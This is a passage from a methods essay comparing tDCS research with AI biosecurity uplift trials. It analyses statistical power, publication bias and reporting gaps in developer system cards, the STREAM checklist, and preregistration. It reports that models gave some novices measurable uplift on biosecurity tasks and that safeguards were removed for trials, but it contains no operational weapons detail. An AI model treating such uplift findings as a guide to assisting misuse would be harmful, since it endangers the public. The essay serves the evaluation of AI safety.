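| Pooled effect as published | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Pooled effect as recalculated | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The recalculated pooled effects were all smaller, but the last one is based on only two studies. When Alsalti and colleagues added effects they could match only by trial and error, the pooled figures became 0.70, 0.40 and 0.65, one of which was above the published value. Removing outliers increased all three published estimates. The errors therefore make the size of the apparent benefit uncertain, but they do not fully account for it.

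The checks for publication bias were weak. All three meta-analysis teams used funnel plots, and two also used trim-and-fill. One of these two called the bias "minor" and the other called it "minimal", while the third team drew no conclusion. Only the third team reported looking for unpublished work, in a trial registry and a database of theses. None had preregistered their analysis or shared their data or code. Alsalti and colleagues took the first three suitable meta-analyses they found, so these problems may be either more or less common in the rest of the field.

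### Uplift studies that stay private

Testing for publication bias requires a reasonable number of published studies with comparable results. The literature on AI and biological weapons does not yet have enough such studies, and some of its trials may never be published.

Interviews by Paskov and colleagues give a rough idea of how many uplift studies go unpublished. In July and August 2025, they approached 53 people with experience of such studies, and 16 agreed to talk. Of the 16 studies they discussed, nine were published, four were under review and three (19%) were not expected to be published, because of proprietary or security concerns. Even if the 16 studies were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the unpublished share would run from about 7% to 43%.

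The interviewees were not a random sample, because Paskov and colleagues started with researchers who had published studies and asked each for further contacts. This method tends to miss people whose work is secret. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others. Paskov and colleagues attribute this to limits on what company staff can disclose, not to a lack of company studies. The true share of unpublished studies is therefore probably higher than 19%.

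A company might keep every study private whatever it finds, so these three studies are not necessarily a case of publication bias. But security concerns can depend on the result. Reviewers have more reason to hold back a trial in which AI helped people plan an attack, because it contains more dangerous information than one in which AI didn't help.

Published reports can also leave out too much. AI developers describe a model and its safety tests in reports called model cards or system cards. One interviewee complained that you often can't tell from a model card whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a planning exercise. Another pointed out that outside researchers can negotiate a right to publish in their contract, though Paskov and colleagues note that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power.

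### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's system cards describe several trials with experts. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders scored the plans on a 96-point scheme that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

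| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with internet only | 6 | not given in the written results |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic reports that the group with Mythos Preview wrote "significantly better" plans than the group with only the internet. The written results do not include a p-value, a confidence interval or the name of a statistical test. In its description of the trial, Anthropic also does not say whether participants were randomly assigned or whether graders knew which group wrote each plan.

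With 12 people in one group and six in the other, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/12 + 1/6) = 0.5 standard deviations.

A difference would therefore have to be at least 1.06 standard deviations to be significant in a standard two-sided test. If the observed difference was exactly that large, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 2.1. If the true difference was one standard deviation, which is a large effect, the trial would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it. Assuming Anthropic meant "significantly better" statistically, the result is good evidence that the model helped, but how much it helped is very uncertain.

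The comparisons between models are even less certain. People using Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, regardless of how the control group did. Participants with the model averaged 4.3, and even the best plan had two. Under this rule, a trial could find a very large uplift and still miss the threshold, or meet it with no uplift if biologists could already do the task unaided. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether the plans were dangerous, but it does not measure how much the model helped.

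The same card describes a second "uplift trial", in which ten biologists used the model to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe. External graders did not consider any plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic mentions no control group. Without one, the trial can show how good the plans were but cannot measure uplift, and graders had to guess how much the model contributed to each plan.

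### Newer cards

Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos 5 with ten chemists, seven with access to the model and three with only the internet. The model's card, published in June 2026, reports "significant uplift" over the control group but does not give either group's scores in the results. It is unclear whether "significant" refers to a statistical test or simply means large. If Anthropic used the same kind of two-sided test on numerical scores, the difference between the groups would have had to be at least 1.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

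In another exercise, five teams of three developed biological scenarios, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Again, Anthropic describes no control group. Self-reported uplift can also be wrong, as it was when METR's software developers thought AI was saving them time but it was slowing them down.

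Anthropic considered a third exercise its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching the threshold for novel weapons. Three specialists in plant disease and three other biologists, each paired with an AI expert, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had made up for the difference in expertise.

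That conclusion would need a comparison with teams working without AI, and there were none. If specialist knowledge made no difference on this task, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time, so the ranking is unremarkable. Nobody knows whether specialists would have done better without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours the teams had. This is an expert opinion about how a control group would have performed, and it could be wrong by a wide margin.

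The ranking changed when Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose card appeared in September 2026. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher on average than the three non-specialist teams, although the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The results of the two exercises are compatible with specialists having a modest advantage or none.

Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but it reports no comparison with people working without AI. It says it may omit such trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is a sensible way to save effort, and it need not cause publication bias, since Anthropic can decide before seeing any results. But outsiders then have no new measurement of uplift and must rely on Anthropic's judgement that the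 model is not much more capable than its predecessor.

Anthropic improved one aspect of reporting in the September card by plotting each expert's rating of the model as a separate dot, which shows disagreements that an average would hide. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four for uplift.

### Other developers

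In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the human uplift trials of seven AI companies. It listed one for Anthropic, graded by the consulting firm Deloitte, and "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published a trial of GPT-4 in January 2024, so its entry can't mean that it had never run one. OpenAI's account of that trial gives average gains and explains the statistical correction, which makes it more informative than Anthropic's descriptions of its trials for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

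A company that publishes a trial with missing details exposes itself to criticism it would avoid by publishing nothing. Readers can see the shortcomings of Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic describes its trials. "None" in the comparison could mean that a company ran no trial or that it ran one and kept it private.

Google has given few details about other safety tests. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted the 150-page card with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that Google often named a test and claimed to have learned from it without giving the result, and he found several cases of this in Anthropic's card too.

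Leaving out a result because of what it showed is a small-scale form of publication bias, and readers usually cannot tell whether this has happened. Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold details of a dangerous task, but that reason seldom applies to the number of participants or the width of a confidence interval.

### A standard for reporting

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for improving these reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum requirements and none otherwise.

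Among other things, developers should identify the exact model version, give a measure of uncertainty, describe the graders and how often they agreed, and report any serious disagreement about what the results meant. They should also state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit on that item, they must disclose whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues imagine, for example, a developer telling the British and American AI institutes beforehand that an uplift of 30 percentage points among novices would count towards a higher risk level.

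They wrote the 28 criteria for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for models, and say that this version of STREAM does not cover everything a human study should report. An appendix gives preliminary advice based on interviews with researchers. Developers should explain:

- how they chose and designed the task, and whether they consulted experts;
- how they recruited participants, and what education and experience those participants had;
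- which models participants used, with what safeguards, tools and training;
- how they tried to prevent contamination and other rule-breaking;
- what the study had enough power to show.

Anthropic's account of the virology trial for Mythos Preview follows some of this advice. It includes the participants' level of education, the time limit, the size of each group, the structure of the grading scheme and the removal of the model's safeguards. It does not cover recruitment, training in AI, measures against contamination or statistical power. Anthropic gives its threshold of 1.8 critical failures but does not say whether it registered that figure before the trial.

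STREAM also addresses the security problem by letting developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the full results, though they would still have to trust that body's judgement.

The checklist is less useful against publication bias because none of its criteria requires developers to list every trial they started. A company could score full marks for the trials it reports while leaving out others. In their appendix, McCaslin and colleagues do refer readers to registries and reporting rules from medicine and economics, which partly address this problem.

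### Which way the bias runs

The incentives to withhold or promote a result in uplift research depend on the subject and on who is running the study.

In studies of ordinary work, AI developers want large effects and academic researchers can publish clear effects more easily, so both have incentives to report high estimates, much as in the stimulation literature. But surprising negative results can also attract attention, as METR's finding that AI slowed software developers down did.

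A developer that finds a large uplift in a weapons study may have to delay a release or add expensive safeguards, so it has a reason to stop at a small trial, emphasise that no plan was complete or publish few details. But a finding of uplift also advertises the model's capability and helps to justify restrictions that annoy customers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic stated that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift".

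The consequences of such a statement for the developer depend on the threshold. Anthropic already applied the safeguards for its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, so admitting that a model might have reached it changed little. The pressure against such an admission is greater at the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. Readers most need full results in a close case like this, where the developer also has the most to lose from an unfavourable result.

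Safety organisations have the opposite incentive, because evidence of danger supports their case for regulation and may help them raise money. But they may also want to protect a reputation for accuracy, and Active Site did publish a trial in which the AI group did slightly worse on the primary outcome. Security reviewers are more likely to approve a reassuring result than a detailed account of successful planning. Journals prefer striking results in either direction.

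To see how much these filters could matter, suppose AI truly multiplies people's success rate by 1.5, and many teams run trials with a standard error of 0.33 on the log scale, as in the invented trial of 100 people.

| What reaches the public | Share of trials withheld | Typical published risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 0% | 1.5 |
| Only trials with an estimated ratio of 2 or less | 19% | 1.3 |
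| Only trials with a significant benefit | 77% | 2.3 |

The second row represents strict security review, and the third represents journals that print only positive findings. The security filter happens to withhold about the same share of trials as Paskov and colleagues' interviewees did. It causes less distortion than the journal filter because it withholds far fewer trials, but it could still seriously affect risk assessments because it removes the trials that would cause the most concern.

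The evidence does not show which filter is stronger in misuse research, because the published record includes both null results and claims of significant uplift, and nobody has a full list of the trials that companies and governments have run. Readers should therefore expect studies of office work to overstate the benefits of AI somewhat, but should not automatically adjust the results of misuse studies in either direction.

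The standard tests could make matters worse, because their users usually assume that the missing results are disappointing. With the security filter in the table, a trial is significant only if its estimated ratio is above about 1.92, and it is made public only if the ratio is at most 2, so every significant result that readers saw would have a p-value between about 0.037 and 0.05. A reviewer who drew a p-curve would probably conclude that the researchers had searched for significance and found no real effect, when the strongest evidence of uplift had been classified.

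## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The history of brain stimulation suggests a simple argument about AI:

1. Small samples, flexible outcomes, failed blinding and unpublished results led researchers to exaggerate the benefits of stimulation.
2. Uplift studies have the same faults.
3. Published claims of uplift are therefore probably exaggerated too.

The claim about stimulation is well supported. Small samples demonstrably exaggerate effects, some researchers admitted reporting results selectively, and several striking findings disappeared when others repeated the experiments. Nobody has measured how much each fault contributed, but the argument doesn't depend on knowing this.

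The claim about uplift studies is only partly true. Their median sample is several times larger than that of a typical tDCS experiment, and Active Site named its primary outcome in advance and published a null result. But participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and some company trials are as small as the smallest stimulation studies.

Even if every uplift study had all four faults, the conclusion would not follow automatically. Estimates from small samples are most inflated when the true effect is small and readers see mainly significant results. When the true effect is 1.5 standard deviations, the significant estimates are hardly inflated, even with 20 people per group.

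Suspicion is still a sensible starting point. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that replications typically find effects less than half the original size, and recommends similar caution about single uplift trials. How far to move from that initial suspicion depends on the study.

### A large effect on computer-based tasks

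The best case against the argument is a study by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (a company that evaluates AI models), SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. They gave 57 biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten of them, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered 206 written questions between them over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one of four longer tasks that involved several steps of coding or planning.

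Participants had at least an hour and a half for each written question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the AI condition could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers. People in the control condition had only the internet and other non-AI sources. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it.

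Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Dashes in the table mark scores missing from the written results.

| Tasks | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% | 22% | – |
| Working with human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% | 41% (average model) |
| Molecular biology methods | – | 25% | 33% | 49% |
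| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | – | 42% | – | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 28% | – | 21% (best model) |
| One of three coding tasks | 17% | 78% | – | – |
| Long virology task | 58% | 53% | – | – |

The study's headline figure for the benefit of AI, 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI were right about three and a half times as often.

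The study used random assignment only for the longer tasks. On the written questions, each of the ten participants alternated between working with AI and without it. This controls for differences in ability, as in tDCS experiments that test everyone twice, but participants could predict which condition came next. They may also have learned things from the AI that helped them later without it, which would make uplift look smaller. With only ten people, some of whom may have had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, it is hard to know how much other novices would benefit.

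The paper mentions no preregistration, so readers can't tell whether overall accuracy was planned as the main result. The choice matters little here because the gains appear on nearly every set. The researchers who collected the data also had no access to most of the correct answers and didn't see the results until the end.

The study platform logged every use of its models, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that control participants could have used AI elsewhere. Most people who answered the written questions were staff working in person, and they had little reason to cheat because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Any cheating by controls would have reduced the gap between the groups.

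Participants' expectations are unlikely to explain the result. An odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to roughly 0.8 standard deviations. If expecting AI to help raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations by itself, removing that benefit would still leave an odds ratio of about 2.4. Extra persistence would probably not have helped the controls much either, because their scores hardly improved as they worked.

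Uplift researchers can also test the treatment without a person, which stimulation researchers cannot do. On many tasks the models alone scored higher than the novices who used them, so a novice who copied the answers would have gained a great deal. The gain therefore has an obvious cause, unlike most reported effects of stimulation on thinking. A replication might find a smaller effect, but an effect half as large on the logarithmic scale would still double the odds of a correct answer.

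Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. This comparison is less secure because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had an hour and a half or more.

### Test questions and real danger

A large, genuine effect on test questions may be weak evidence of what people can do outside the test. About four in five AI users asked a model directly for an answer, and one participant reported mostly finding answers, not learning the underlying biology. The AI users' scores may largely measure how reliably they passed on what the model told them. Getting answers this way is useful to someone with a well-defined question, but a person planning real work has to decide what to ask and recognise when the answer is wrong.

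The long virology task may illustrate this limit. The researchers gave everyone a key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the controls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had helped mainly by finding the right literature, so providing the paper removed the advantage. This explanation is plausible, but only 15 people did the task, and the groups' average scores would have had to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. The instructions also omitted a section that the scoring scheme required, so the researchers had to drop some scoring criteria.

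Laboratory results differ more clearly. Active Site's participants used models of the same generation, and the odds ratio for completing its core tasks was 0.78, with an interval from about 0.20 to 3.0. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between that result and 4.16 is 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.02). The two studies involved different people and kinds of work, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it suggests that uplift measured on test questions is a poor guide to uplift in a laboratory.

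Manual skill is only part of the reason, since Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the Active Site failures to choices that participants could have made correctly on a computer. Test questions are also clear and include the necessary facts, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench may not know which facts matter.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review by Stephen Turner, focuses mostly on what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, had worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years before writing it. The research institute Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that models quickly reach the top scores on public tests, even those designed to capture practical laboratory skill. It concluded that such tests almost always leave out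 real-world complications.

Test scores can mislead in other ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences by using simple features such as length, without understanding the biology. But some tests are more informative than others. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, while recent improvements are mostly on difficult tasks that should be more relevant to real risks.

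Even a score for something closer to misuse can be hard to interpret. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. Some of the plans written with it contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. Good instructions from a model therefore do not guarantee that its users will do much better than people with a search engine. The radiological result also needs repeating, because testing each of the four fields at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 19% of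 the time if the model had no effect.

The laboratory results are still not reassuring. *From Protocol to Pipette*, also by Turner, points out that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's manual skill would then hardly matter, and the computer-based results would be more relevant. Turner calls this combination relatively unexplored. Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience in the laboratory offers little protection anyway, because amateurs and even high-school students learn the basic skills.

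The comparison with brain stimulation works well when people treat test scores as a measure of danger. tDCS reliably changes the size of muscle twitches, which led many researchers to expect better memory or faster learning, but these benefits mostly failed to appear. In both cases, people infer something that matters more from something easy to measure.

### Repeating a study and updating it

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines replicability as asking the same question with new data. In uplift research, this could mean *repeating* a study with the same model to check whether the original result was right, or *updating* it with a newer model to find out how much uplift there is now.

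Stimulation researchers can repeat each other's work years later, as Reteig and colleagues did with a study of the attentional blink, because they can still apply the same current.

AI developers withdraw old models and modify those that remain, so uplift researchers may not be able to get the original treatment. They can keep an unchanged copy only if the developer lets them download the model. Some treatments also change during the study. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, according to a senior author's account published by METR. Claude Opus 4 was released halfway through data collection for the study by Zhang and colleagues, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

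Suppose that in one trial 40% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it. Two years later, another team runs the same trial with a newer model and finds success rates of 40% and 36%. The risk ratio has fallen from 2.0 to 1.1, which could have several explanations:

- Chance exaggerated the original result or hid real uplift in the later one.
- The newer model refuses more requests or gives worse advice on this task.
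- The control group has improved, perhaps because ordinary search results now include answers written by AI.
- The later participants were more skilled, or worse at using AI.

With 50 people per group in both trials, the two ratios do not differ significantly (p = 0.16), so the difference between them may be due to chance. If the control group really has improved, people with the AI system are as capable as before and people without it are now nearly as capable, so the failed replication is not reassuring about safety.

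The same uncertainty applies if an early trial finds nothing and a later one finds uplift. The natural explanation is that the AI improved, and the improvements Rodriguez and colleagues found in newer models support it. But the early trial could have been too small to detect an existing effect, or the later result could be a false positive. Because the model always changes, researchers can explain away any disagreement between studies by citing that change, much as defenders of stimulation attributed failures to differences in current or electrode position.

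A trial can separate these explanations by giving one group the old model, one the new model and one no AI, provided the old model is still available. Comparing the old model with no AI repeats the original study under current conditions, and comparing the two models shows what the newer one adds. Dividing the same number of people among three groups instead of two makes the standard error of each comparison about 22% larger. According to METR's published account, adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants, because most of a trial's costs are fixed.

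Detailed records also help. Rodriguez and colleagues could examine the old models' mistakes because Active Site had kept its participants' conversations and notebooks. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recorded how people interacted with the AI system and the laboratory equipment. These records can't replace a measured success rate, but they may stay useful longer because researchers can check whether a new model still makes the mistakes that stopped people before.

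### What each kind of mistake costs

If researchers wrongly claim that stimulation improves memory, other people waste time and money on it, and some patients may put off a better treatment. If they wrongly conclude that an AI system gives no dangerous uplift, the developer may release it without adequate safeguards, and people could die. This difference changes how much evidence should be enough to act on, but it doesn't make a claim of uplift more likely to be true.

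Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model gives dangerous uplift. Adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary costs one unit, and leaving out necessary ones costs *L* units. A developer runs a trial and adds safeguards if the p-value falls below a chosen threshold. The expected cost of the developer's mistakes is

0.9 × false alarm rate × 1 + 0.1 × miss rate × *L*.

The table assumes a trial with 80% power at the usual one-sided 5% threshold. A looser threshold causes more false alarms but fewer misses.

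| When the developer adds safeguards | Expected cost if a miss costs 1 | Expected cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| If p is below 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| If p is below 0.05 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| If p is below 0.005 | 0.06 | 5.4 |
| Never | 0.10 | 10.0 |

Strict thresholds work well when both mistakes are equally harmful. Claims about brain stimulation or office productivity are closer to this case, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold that suits them, p < 0.005. When a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, running a trial with the usual 5% threshold does worse than adding safeguards without a trial, so the trial is worth running only if the developer is prepared to act on weak evidence.

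The developer should then add safeguards whenever the probability of dangerous uplift exceeds 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. A small trial with no significant result cannot bring the probability that low. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With that chance of detecting dangerous uplift, a null result would lower its probability only from 10% to 7%. To bring it below 1%, a trial would need about 92% power.

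The conclusion of this example depends heavily on invented values for the harm caused by a miss and by a false alarm. If the assumed harm from a miss is large enough, no trial could justify a release. False alarms can also do serious harm, since excessive safeguards may block scientists working on vaccines or treatments. Developers and governments therefore need to state and defend their own estimates of both harms.

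The harm from missing a risk also depends on whether the developer can correct the mistake. The account published by METR proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each model released in between. It limits this proposal to releases that are largely reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The account also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

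Researchers should not relax their standards for describing a result just because missing a real effect would be harmful. A p-value of 0.30 may justify extra precautions, but it does not show that AI helped. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk. Researchers who report every weak signal as established uplift will eventually lose the credibility they need to warn of real danger.

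### Which lessons transfer

The lesson about small samples applies fully to AI uplift studies, because the statistics are the same whether the intervention is brain stimulation or a chatbot. It also applies to null results, which matter more in misuse research because people may take them as permission to release a model. A small sample can be enough when the effect is very large, but only if independent evidence shows that it is large, such as the models' own scores on the test questions.

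In both fields, researchers can choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results, and the right remedy is to name a primary outcome in advance. Brain stimulation researchers are presumed to use this flexibility to find benefits. The same presumption applies to AI uplift studies only when they measure ordinary work, because a developer running a misuse study may prefer to find no uplift.

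The lesson about blinding partly applies. Uplift researchers can blind scorers and analysts but usually not participants. When they want to measure the effect of access to AI, the confidence that access gives people is part of the effect. In a tDCS study, a similar boost in confidence from wearing the headset would count against the claim that the current works.

Because some results went unpublished, the published record overstated the benefit of brain stimulation, and it is more likely to err in the same direction for AI in office work. The bias can be the opposite in misuse studies, where companies and security reviewers may hold back the trials that found the most uplift. The published record could then understate the danger.

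The stimulation literature is less helpful for choosing what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites an argument by Vazire and colleagues that psychology's reformers focused on statistics and neglected other questions, including whether a test measures the right thing. Uplift researchers who copied only the statistical reforms could run a large, preregistered trial that precisely measures the wrong thing, such as how well people pass on a model's answers.

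## What to fix before an uplift study begins

If researchers write down in advance what a study will measure, their colleagues can object while there is still time to change it.

A preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses, outcomes and analyses that researchers make before they see the data. It is often only a few pages long. Many teams also write a longer statistical analysis plan, which gives the exact tests, the treatment of missing data and sometimes the computer code. They may finish this plan after the study has started, but it still limits their freedom to pick a flattering result, as long as they don't yet know which group did better.

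In a registered report, researchers also submit their design and analysis plan to a journal before collecting data, and reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better control group. If the journal accepts the design, it commits to publishing the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This reduces publication bias as well as flexible analysis.

### A registered report on mind-wandering

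*Increasing propensity to mind-wander with transcranial direct current stimulation* (Axelrod, Rees and colleagues, 2015) reported that people's thoughts strayed from a dull task more often when they received anodal tDCS over the left prefrontal cortex. The effect was very large, at 1.24 standard deviations, and a second experiment in the paper found it again. But each group had only roughly 10 to 20 people.

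Boayue, Csifcsák and colleagues (2018) tested the claim in a registered report, *Increasing propensity to mind-wander by transcranial direct current stimulation*, with 192 people in Tromsø, Amsterdam and Göttingen. They worked out the equipment and procedure with the original team. Participants watched digits appear on a screen for 40 minutes and pressed a key for every digit except 3. At intervals they rated from 1 to 4 how far their thoughts had wandered. Half received 1 milliampere of stimulation for the first 20 minutes, and the other half received sham stimulation. The main outcome was each person's average rating.

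Before the first session, Boayue and colleagues froze their analysis code in a public repository and committed to checking the results after 120 people and again after every 18 more. They would stop early only if the 95% interval for the effect lay entirely above zero. Otherwise they would continue to 192 people, the most they could afford. Simmons and colleagues showed that repeated checks normally produce extra false positives. Boayue and colleagues estimated this risk in advance by simulating 10,000 experiments at each of a range of effect sizes. With up to five checks, the plan had a 4.0% chance of falsely detecting an increase in mind-wandering and 80% power to detect an effect of 0.39.

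None of the five looks at the data met the stopping rule. In the final estimate, people who received real stimulation reported slightly less mind-wandering (−0.11 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.38 to 0.17). The data were about 11 times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it increased mind-wandering.

The format ruled out several ways of rescuing the original claim. The researchers could not replace the main outcome with one of the four other performance measures they had recorded, although none of those showed an effect of stimulation either. Participants in Göttingen reported less mind-wandering than those in Tromsø. The researchers treated a related difference between the laboratories as probably spurious, because it came from 18 comparisons. They also had no reason to fear that a null result would be hard to publish.

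A registered report does not settle every objection. Boayue and colleagues suggest that 1 milliampere may be too weak to affect the brain. They may be right, but the original experiment used the same current, so a weak current can't explain why it found an effect and theirs did not. *Transcranial stimulation of the frontal lobes increases propensity of mind-wandering* (Axelrod, Zhu and Qiu, 2018) reported the effect again with a larger sample in another country. A later experiment, *Prefrontal tDCS is unable to modulate mind wandering propensity*, tested each person with both real and sham stimulation and found strong evidence that stimulation had no effect on people's reports of mind wandering.

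The Tromsø group then ran an experiment with 60 people in which a more focused form of tDCS seemed to reduce mind-wandering, but the group had not preregistered its final analysis. Alexandersen, Csifcsák and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 100 people in a registered report, *The effect of transcranial direct current stimulation*. The estimated effect shrank from −0.23 to 0.00, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.19. The new study had only about 62% power to detect an effect as large as the first estimate, so a nonsignificant result alone would have been weak evidence against an effect of that size. The interval is more informative because it excludes the first estimate.

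Alexandersen and colleagues also show that keeping to a plan can mean keeping odd data. Four participants responded strangely, for example by pressing only one key or tapping almost twice as often as required. The registered rules justified excluding only one of them, so the other three stayed in the analysis. The researchers also disclosed that they had already collected data from 43 people when they registered their public repository, though they had registered the full analysis before the first session and did not open the data until the end.

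### Changing the plan

Active Site's trial shows how registration works when a long study doesn't go as expected. The researchers registered their protocol before participants began and a separate analysis plan during the study, before they learned who had used AI. The first registration also fixed when a statistician would draw random numbers from a public source run by NIST, the US standards agency, so nobody could repeat the random assignment until it produced convenient groups.

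*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists several later changes to the study plan. On the second day, after few participants had passed an introductory measuring exercise, the researchers doubled the error allowed for moving on. Before anyone had submitted a DNA sample, they cut the required yield to a fifth of the original because the kits could not produce more. They lowered the target for the virus task after the trial had ended. They also replaced the planned z-test, which is unreliable when few people succeed, with Fisher's exact test.

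How much a change matters depends mainly on what the researchers knew when they made it.

| When researchers make the change | Example | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first participant | Boayue and colleagues covered a display that could have revealed who was receiving sham stimulation | Update the registration |
| During the study, before any results on that outcome | Active Site lowered the required DNA yield | Disclose the change and the reason |
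| After seeing results, but not which group they came from | Active Site lowered the virus target and changed the statistical test | Disclose the change and report the result both ways |
| After learning which group did better | Active Site pooled all five tasks | Label the analysis exploratory |

Correcting a typing error or a translation before the study starts is harmless, but a new success criterion always matters. It changes what the study measures, even if nobody could have chosen it to favour one group.

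A change made blind can still alter a conclusion by luck. The one-sided p-value of 0.059 for the cell-growing task, for example, comes from Fisher's exact test. With the same success rates, the original z-test would have given

z = (0.688 − 0.553) / √(0.621 × 0.379 × (1/77 + 1/76)) = 1.73,

or p = 0.042. The switch therefore moved this secondary result from one side of 0.05 to the other. The reason for it, too few successes, applied to the core sequence but not to a task that 95 people completed. Because the researchers made the switch before unblinding, there is no ground for suspecting them of burying a benefit. But readers can judge how fragile the result is only if they see both p-values. On the primary outcome the choice made no difference, since the z-test gives p = 0.64 and Fisher's test gives 0.76.

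### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed account so far of what an uplift team should decide in advance. It groups 33 guidelines under five principles. Four come from a standard textbook on experiments by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, and the fifth from the open-science movement.

| Principle | Question | Decisions to register |
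|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure the ability that matters? | Task, primary outcome and scoring scheme |
| Internal validity | Did access to AI cause the difference? | Random assignment, control group and checks for contamination |
| External validity | For which people, tasks and models does the result hold? | Population, setting and model version |
| Statistical conclusion validity | How large is the effect, and how certain is the estimate? | Sample size, test and significance threshold |
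| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check and repeat the work? | Where the plan, data and code will be available |

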